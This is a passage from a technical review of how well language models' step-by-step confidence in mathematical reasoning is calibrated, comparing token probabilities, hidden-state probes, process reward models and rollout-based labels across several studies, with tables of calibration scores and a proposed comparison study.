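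The graph version ranked better than token entropy, with a higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it was worse calibrated in seven of them, with a higher ECE. Its ECE ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, although the researchers describe their scores as well calibrated.

The researchers also ran their method on the human labels in PRM800K. The best wording-based version reached an AUROC of 0.82 and the graph version 0.66. These results support using agreement with correct solutions to find errors that people recognize. They don't test GPT-4's confidence in the steps it wrote, because its token probabilities were not available and the dataset contains no confidence ratings. The researchers report no ECE for this test.

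### Information that the ratings leave out

Theron could not determine whether his models failed to detect their errors or detected them but failed to express this as a percentage. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second possibility, though for different models. They trained small probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B to predict whether each step was correct. The test labels came from DeepSeek-R1, which had matched 95% of the human labels in a sample from PRM800K.

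The researchers scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of flagged steps that are wrong as the method flags more steps. Random scores give an area near the share of all steps that are wrong.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.173 | 0.061 |
| P(true) | 0.164 | 0.059 |
| Highest token probability | 0.221 | 0.106 |
| Probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels | 0.534 | 0.650 |
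| Probe trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels | 0.558 | 0.673 |

P(true) was no better than random scores, while the probes found many of the errors. The model's internal states therefore contain information about mistakes that asking it directly doesn't reveal. The comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on about 32,000 labelled solutions and P(true) had no training. When Qwen3-8B labelled its own steps for the last row, it saw the correct answer, which a model doesn't have when it rates its steps as it writes.

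Ni and colleagues also trained a probe for Qwen3-32B in its "thinking" mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. They treated each sentence as a step, and the probe scored 0.676 on MATH, so the approach also works on longer, less tidy reasoning. Like the study's other scores, however, this one measures ranking rather than calibration.

### Confidence in single facts

Calibration is easier to test when a step makes one factual claim. In *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions such as which of two directors won an Academy Award first. The models listed their evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Quentin Tarantino, year of first Academy Award, 1994), and gave a confidence for each triplet.

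The main dataset, JEMHopQA, has 1,000 Japanese test questions with reference triplets. GPT-4.1 compared each of the models' triplets with these, and its judgments matched human ones 93% to 100% of the time in a check of 300 samples. The label records whether a fact is right, not whether an inference is valid, so an earlier mistake doesn't affect the labels of later steps.

The table gives the ECE for confidence in the triplets.

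| Source of confidence | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-4-Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Stated as a number after written reasoning | 0.305 | 0.295 | 0.500 |
| Stated in words, such as "almost certain" | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.491 |
| Share of ten sampled answers with the same triplet | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |

Counting repeated answers gave much better calibration than asking the models for their confidence, especially with Phi-4, whose ratings barely varied in Theron's study. Breaking the reasoning into triplets didn't by itself improve the calibration of stated confidence. When the models gave a single confidence rating for the whole chain of evidence, the ECEs were 0.295, 0.285 and 0.516, about the same as for separate triplets.

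A formula fitted afterwards reduced the ECE of the stated numbers to 0.125 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.137 for Llama-4-Maverick, but only to 0.326 for Phi-4. After the same adjustment, the confidence GPT-4.1-mini expressed in words had a lower ECE than sampling (0.054 against 0.139) but a worse Brier score (0.227 against 0.197). It matched average accuracy well but was worse than sampling at separating true triplets from false ones.

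Sampling also helped find correct answers that rested on a false triplet. Using the lowest triplet confidence to detect these answers gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.84, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence in the answer. Sampling works less well when the model makes the same mistake every time. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 false triplets that appeared in all ten samples, and about half contained a number close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871.

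### Coverage of models and labels

None of these studies had a leading model from 2026 rate its own steps. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 only as the judge, and he warns that his results may not extend to models with 70 billion parameters or more, or to models trained to reason at length. The Stepwise Confidence Attribution study included one larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, on MoreHopQA. Its token probability had an AUROC of 0.45, above the smaller models' 0.25 to 0.40 but worse than chance. Its token entropy had an AUROC of 0.61, about the same as the best of the smaller models. The researchers did not ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, so the test does not show whether stated confidence improves with model size.

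*ConfProBench* (2025) tests the stated confidence of models that handle both images and text, including how well calibrated it is. The models judge reasoning steps and rate their confidence in their verdicts. However, a model might be well calibrated as a judge and still overconfident about steps it has just written.

Correct answers were available to the judges in Theron's study and in the mathematics tests of the other studies. *ScalePRM* (2025) argues that this can bias step labels towards the final outcome, so that a judge accepts flawed steps when the answer is right and rejects sound ones when it is wrong. Reward models trained on labels made with the reference answer had a slightly lower average F1 score on ProcessBench (66.4) than those trained on labels from repeated checks of each step without it (67.5). The gap is small and supports the explanation only indirectly. The researchers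 also labelled 788 steps by hand, but used them to compare repeated checks with a single check, not to measure the effect of showing the answer.

If the effect is real, it would blur the difference between the two kinds of label, because a judge's verdict on a step would partly reflect whether the solution succeeded. Researchers could measure the effect by having the same judge label the same steps with and without the answer, then comparing both sets of labels with human labels, separately for solutions that reached a correct final answer and those that did not.

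## Confidence tested against the chance of a correct final answer

Some studies judge confidence by whether it predicts a correct final answer, not by whether each step is valid. They compare confidence with the correctness of the solution's own final answer, or of the answers a model reaches when it continues from a prefix of the solution.

### Token probability and the final answer

Zhao compared token probabilities with the correctness of final answers, using one solution by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 300 GSM8K problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.195 at the first step to 0.357 at the eighth when each bin held an equal number of steps. With bins of equal width, it rose from 0.186 to 0.312.

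Confidence stayed close to 82%, although Zhao interprets the rise as growing overconfidence. The equal-width ECE is therefore the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. The last column below gives this share, calculated by assuming a constant confidence of 81.6%.

| Step | Solutions that reach it | ECE, equal-sized bins | ECE, equal-width bins | Implied share of correct answers |
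|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 0.195 | 0.186 | 63% |
| Fourth | 225 | 0.216 | 0.218 | 60% |
| Sixth | 89 | 0.242 | 0.232 | 58% |
| Eighth | 25 | 0.357 | 0.312 | 50% |

Every step in a solution has the same final-answer label, so the share of correct answers can change from step to step only because shorter solutions drop out. Longer solutions were correct less often, probably because they belong to harder problems. The rising ECE therefore shows that token probability depended little on difficulty, not that the model's judgment got worse partway through a solution.

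The value for the eighth step is also very uncertain. With 25 solutions, a share of one half has a margin of error of about ±20 points. Ten equal-sized bins hold only two or three steps each, so even perfectly calibrated ratings of 81% would have an expected ECE of about 0.22.

The apparent overconfidence also depends on the conversion formula, which adds 1.5 to the average log-probability and applies the logistic function. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so the resulting confidence can't exceed 81.8%. In a later run on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the same model got about 90% right, so the same formula would have made it look underconfident by about eight points at the first step. Zhao says that the trend is not direct evidence about the correctness of individual steps.

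His main result uses a different signal, the entropy of the answers from five short continuations sampled from each prefix. This entropy is zero when all five answers agree and rises as they become more varied. On the full GSM8K set, solutions whose entropy fell at every step were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the others. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

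A rise in entropy can reveal a mistake that the model sometimes corrects. In the flawed solution to Ana's problem, the invented success probabilities were 0.95, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. If 12 and 7 dollars were the only answers, the entropy would be 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.06, with a rise at the faulty multiplication. But if the model never corrected the 25, all its continuations would end in 7 dollars and the entropy would fall to zero at once. The signal helps predict which solutions are wrong, but steadily falling entropy doesn't mean the steps are valid.

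Zhao could have run a more informative calibration test by comparing the existing continuations with the answer key. This would have given each of the 1,474 prefixes its own soft rollout label, instead of one shared label per solution.

### Forced answers during the reasoning

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, do give each point in the reasoning its own label. (They are a different team from the one behind *MATH-SHEPHERD*.) Their training method, RLCM, short for Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin, works like this:

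1. The model reasons about a problem, and the software cuts the text at preset numbers of tokens.
2. At each cut $b$, the software adds the marker that ends the model's thinking, which forces an answer. It samples $K$ answers this way, and the share that are right, $Y_b$, is the label.
3. A small probe reads the model's hidden state at the cut and outputs a confidence $C_b$. It learns to predict $Y_b$.
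4. The model earns a reward for a correct final answer, plus a smaller reward for the gap between the probe's average confidence at cuts where $Y_b \geq 0.5$ and its average at the other cuts.

Calibration comes from the third stage, because the loss used to train the probe is lowest when $C_b$ equals the expected success rate. The reward for the gap would not produce calibrated numbers by itself, because the gap is largest when the probe gives 100% at every promising cut and 0% at the rest, even if the promising ones succeed only 60% of the time. The reward changes only the language model, and encourages it to reason in ways that make promising and unpromising cuts easier for the probe to distinguish.

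$Y_b$ resembles a soft rollout label, except that the model must answer without reasoning further. After working out only that six pens cost 18 dollars, a model forced to answer might often get Ana's change wrong, even though it would almost certainly succeed if it carried on. Low confidence from this probe can therefore mean that the model needs to reason further, even if it has made no mistake so far. This makes the probe suitable for deciding when to stop reasoning, but less suitable for finding errors. The points where the reasoning is cut off may also fall in the middle of steps.

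The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared RLCM with GRPO, a standard training method that here rewarded only correct answers. The table gives the ECE of each probe's confidence in the final answer. AIME is a difficult American high-school mathematics competition.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of five mathematics sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.132 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.101 |
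| GRPO | 0.203 | 0.108 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| RLCM | 0.133 | 0.061 | 0.123 | 0.091 |

RLCM's average accuracy was 61.8%, almost the same as GRPO's 62.1%, so its better calibration came with little loss of accuracy. But it was still underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, the model was right 89% of the time, and the ECE came entirely from underconfidence, which implies an average confidence of about 76%. On AIME 2025, it was right 36% of the time, and the average confidence was about 48%. The probe's confidence was lower on the harder benchmark, but it fell only about half as much as accuracy did.

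The researchers also forced answers at several token budgets and found that RLCM had the lowest ECE at nearly all of them. This is good evidence that a probe can forecast success during reasoning, at least for one fairly small model. It doesn't show that the model could state the same forecast if asked, or that the probe can distinguish valid steps from invalid ones.

### Different targets before and after reasoning

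*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first rating is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

These targets are the first and last values of the success probability $V_t^{\pi}$. Before the first step, the prefix is just the problem, so the success probability is the model's solve rate. After the final answer, nothing is left to generate, so it is 0 or 1. A rating in the middle of a solution should match the success probability at that point, which soft rollout labels estimate. Finlay and colleagues leave these intermediate ratings for future work.

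Suppose a model solves a problem in four of eight attempts. If the rating after each answer also had the group's success rate as its target, training would push all eight ratings towards 50%, even if the model could tell which answers were right. Using the result of a single attempt as the target for the rating before reasoning should do less harm. Half the targets would be 1 and half would be 0, so the squared error would still be lowest at 50%. In theory, the single result is only a noisier label for the success rate, although Finlay and colleagues call this a mismatch.

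They tested the choice by swapping the two targets. The table gives the ECE of the rating given after the answer, for two model sizes. BigMathDigits contains problems with numerical answers, like those used in training. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and the last two datasets have factual questions.

| Questions | 7B, matched targets | 7B, swapped | 30B, matched targets | 30B, swapped |
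|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Matching the targets helped in seven of the eight comparisons, including all six on unfamiliar kinds of question. The main results don't include scores for the first rating, so they support the choice of target only for confidence in an answer the model has already given.

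Confidence ratings made before reasoning are particularly easy to misread, because they can have a low calibration error while barely distinguishing problems the model gets right from those it gets wrong. CoCA-lite, a comparison method, collects confidence ratings only at that point. With the 30B model on BigMathDigits, its ECE was 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER. A model that rated every problem at about 83%, its overall accuracy, would get similar scores.

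CALIBER's second rating responded only slightly to the reasoning. On the unfamiliar questions, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points after correct answers and lowered it by 3.6 after wrong ones. Neither rating is about whether a step is valid.

### Reward models tested as forecasters

Researchers have run the full rollout test, with separate continuations from every prefix, on PRMs. These are external scorers, so the results don't show whether a model can judge its own chances. *Know What You Don't Know* tests Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scorer that Zhang and colleagues released, on solutions by six language models. It compares each score with how often the model that wrote the solution reaches a correct final answer from the same prefix. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026), which reused the data, reports eight solutions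 per problem and eight continuations per prefix.

*Know What You Don't Know* also proposes correcting the PRM by replacing its output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of plausible success rates, and training it on rollouts for 500 MATH problems. The table gives the ECE before and after this correction.

| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
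|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The uncorrected errors were mostly overestimates, but Zhang and colleagues meant their PRM to judge the current step, not to predict whether the final answer would be correct. R1-Qwen-7B solves AIME problems 14% of the time, so a score of 95% for a valid opening to one may be right as a judgment of validity but 81 points too high as a forecast of the model's success.

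The AIME results fit this explanation. The gap was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, the most successful of the six models, and smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, which almost never succeeded. A scorer that measured the validity of steps would produce this pattern, since the better model probably writes more valid steps but still usually fails. Calling the PRM "overconfident" is therefore fair only if its users treat the score as a chance of success.

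Some users do. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance of a success, a problem with $p = 0.5$ needs seven attempts and one with $p = 0.1$ needs 44. If a scorer reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, seven attempts give only a 52% chance. In practice, the uncorrected scores led the software to make about one attempt per MATH-500 problem with Llama-3.2-1B, which got 22.8% right. With corrected scores it made about 41, and accuracy rose to 46.2%, close to the 47.6% from always making 64.

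One of the corrected AIME results looks better than it is. Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.4% of the problems, so a scorer that gave every prefix zero would also have an ECE of about 0.004. The other improvements may depend on the details of the correction. When Ma and colleagues fitted their own version of the correction, the ECE on AIME was still between 0.42 and 0.55. Their alternative method reached 0.09 for Llama-3.2-1B and between 0.30 and 0.42 for the other five models. Their uncorrected values also differ from those in the table for the same models and scorer (0.440 instead of 0.279 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, for example), so ECEs from the two papers shouldn't be combined.

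### When another model does the continuing

A score that is well calibrated for one completer can be badly calibrated for another. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* splits the error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score for a prefix, $V^{\pi_1}$ the success probability of the completer that produced the training labels, and $V^{\pi_2}$ that of the completer now in use:

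$$r - V^{\pi_2} = (r - V^{\pi_1}) + (V^{\pi_1} - V^{\pi_2}).$$

The first bracket is the scorer's own error, which better training can reduce. The second is the difference between the two completers' success rates, which would remain even if the scorer had learned its training target perfectly. If the first completer succeeds from a prefix 80% of the time and the second 50%, a score of 0.8 is correct for the first but 0.3 too high for the second.

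Subtracting a constant from the scores would work only if the two completers' success rates differed by the same amount at every prefix. Suppose the first completer succeeds 80% of the time from each of two prefixes, while the second succeeds 50% of the time from one and 10% from the other. Lowering both scores from 0.8 to 0.3 makes them right on average for the second completer, but the two prefixes still get the same score even though it succeeds more often from one of them.

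The study shows the effect on problems that combine text and images. The PRM's errors centred on zero when the problems were of a familiar kind and the completer was the one that had produced its training labels. The researchers then ran 16 continuations per prefix with a weaker 2-billion-parameter model, and the PRM's scores were too high on average, both on a familiar set of geometry problems and on MathVision. The overestimate was larger on MathVision, but those problems were also unfamiliar to the PRM, so the change of completer can't explain all of it.

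The proposed remedy is to train several scorers and give more weight to the lower scores. If two scorers with equal initial weight give 0.9 and 0.5, the combined score might be 0.62 instead of 0.70. This reduces overestimates when the scorers disagree. But if both give 0.8, the combined score stays at 0.8 however weak the new completer is. Finding the new completer's success probability requires rollouts from it, or at least a correction fitted to some of its rollouts.

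### Why the last forecast is enough

The best way to combine step scores into one score for a solution also depends on whether they estimate each step's validity or the chance of a correct final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying the step scores works for PRMs trained on human or judge labels, but PRMs trained on rollouts do better with the last score alone.

The difference arises because forecasts of success follow their own rule. A correct forecast equals the average of the forecasts that could follow it:

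$$V_t^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}^{\pi} \mid s_t\right].$$

Each new forecast therefore replaces the one before. Take two invented solutions to a problem that a model solves 30% of the time:

| | Forecasts after each step | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Solution B | 0.30, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

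Solution A is almost certainly right, but the product of the scores is higher for B, mainly because B has fewer steps. The lowest score doesn't distinguish them because both began with the same hard problem.

The rule also allows a partial test of a model's forecasts without labels. Over many solutions, the forecasts should not rise or fall on average from one step to the next. Passing the test proves little, because a model that always writes 60% would also pass.

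PRMs may mix the two kinds of score. Zhang and colleagues found that a large share of the lowest step scores from existing PRMs fell on the step with the final answer, and concluded that these PRMs had shifted from scoring the process towards scoring the outcome.

### The missing comparison

A literature search found no study that scores the same step confidences against both human and rollout labels. Mavi and colleagues came close, but their two labels were a judge's verdict on the reasoning and the correctness of the final answer.

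*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) compares step confidence with PRM scores instead. For 8,000 solutions to MATH-500 problems, it ranks the steps separately by average token log-probability and by score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It reports an nDCG of 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, and takes this as support for token probability as a measure of step quality.

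That conclusion needs a comparison with random ranking. If a PRM scores nine of a solution's ten steps 1 and the other 0, ranking them at random gives an average nDCG of 0.96. The PRM is also a poor substitute for either label here, because its training data included only solutions on which rollouts and a judge agreed about the error.

A direct comparison would have one model write solutions to problems of varied difficulty. After each step, the researchers would ask the model to rate its confidence that the step follows from the earlier ones and, separately, that its final answer will be right. They should ask in a separate copy of the text and then delete the replies, since Theron found that a written rating can change how the model continues. People who can't see the ratings would judge every step, including those after an error. The same model, with the same settings, would then continue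 the solution at least 16 times from the end of each step.

On most steps, the two labels would agree and reveal little about what the ratings mean. The informative steps are those where they differ:

| Step | Human label | Soft rollout label | Good validity rating | Good success rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid opening to a problem the model solves 5% of the time | 1 | About 0.05 | High | Low |
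| Invented ages that have the right sum | 0 | Near 1 | Low | High |

If a model rated the valid opening low on both questions, it would be reporting its chance of success whichever question it was asked. If it rated the opening high on both, it might be judging only the step. Testing each rating against both labels would distinguish these cases. Repeating the rollouts with a second completer would show how much the result depends on the first completer.

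The human labels would take most of the effort. Labeling 125 solutions of eight steps each, or 1,000 steps in total, would require only 16,000 continuations but about 270 hours of reading at the pace of the Olympiad annotators. If 80% of the steps were valid and the correlation between steps in the same solution were 0.3, the margin of error on the 80% would be about ±4.4 percentage points. Results for each confidence level would be less precise.

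A smaller version could reuse existing labels. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 526 of the solutions in ProcessBench, which have human labels up to the first error, and Ding and colleagues have already run eight rollouts per step on the benchmark with the same model as the completer. If they kept the success counts, researchers would only need to collect the model's confidence by showing it each prefix and asking both questions. Each rating would then have a human label for validity and a rollout label from the model that gave the rating. Researchers would have to reweight the results because ProcessBench balances correct and incorrect final answers, and they could not recover the disputed solutions that the benchmark discarded.
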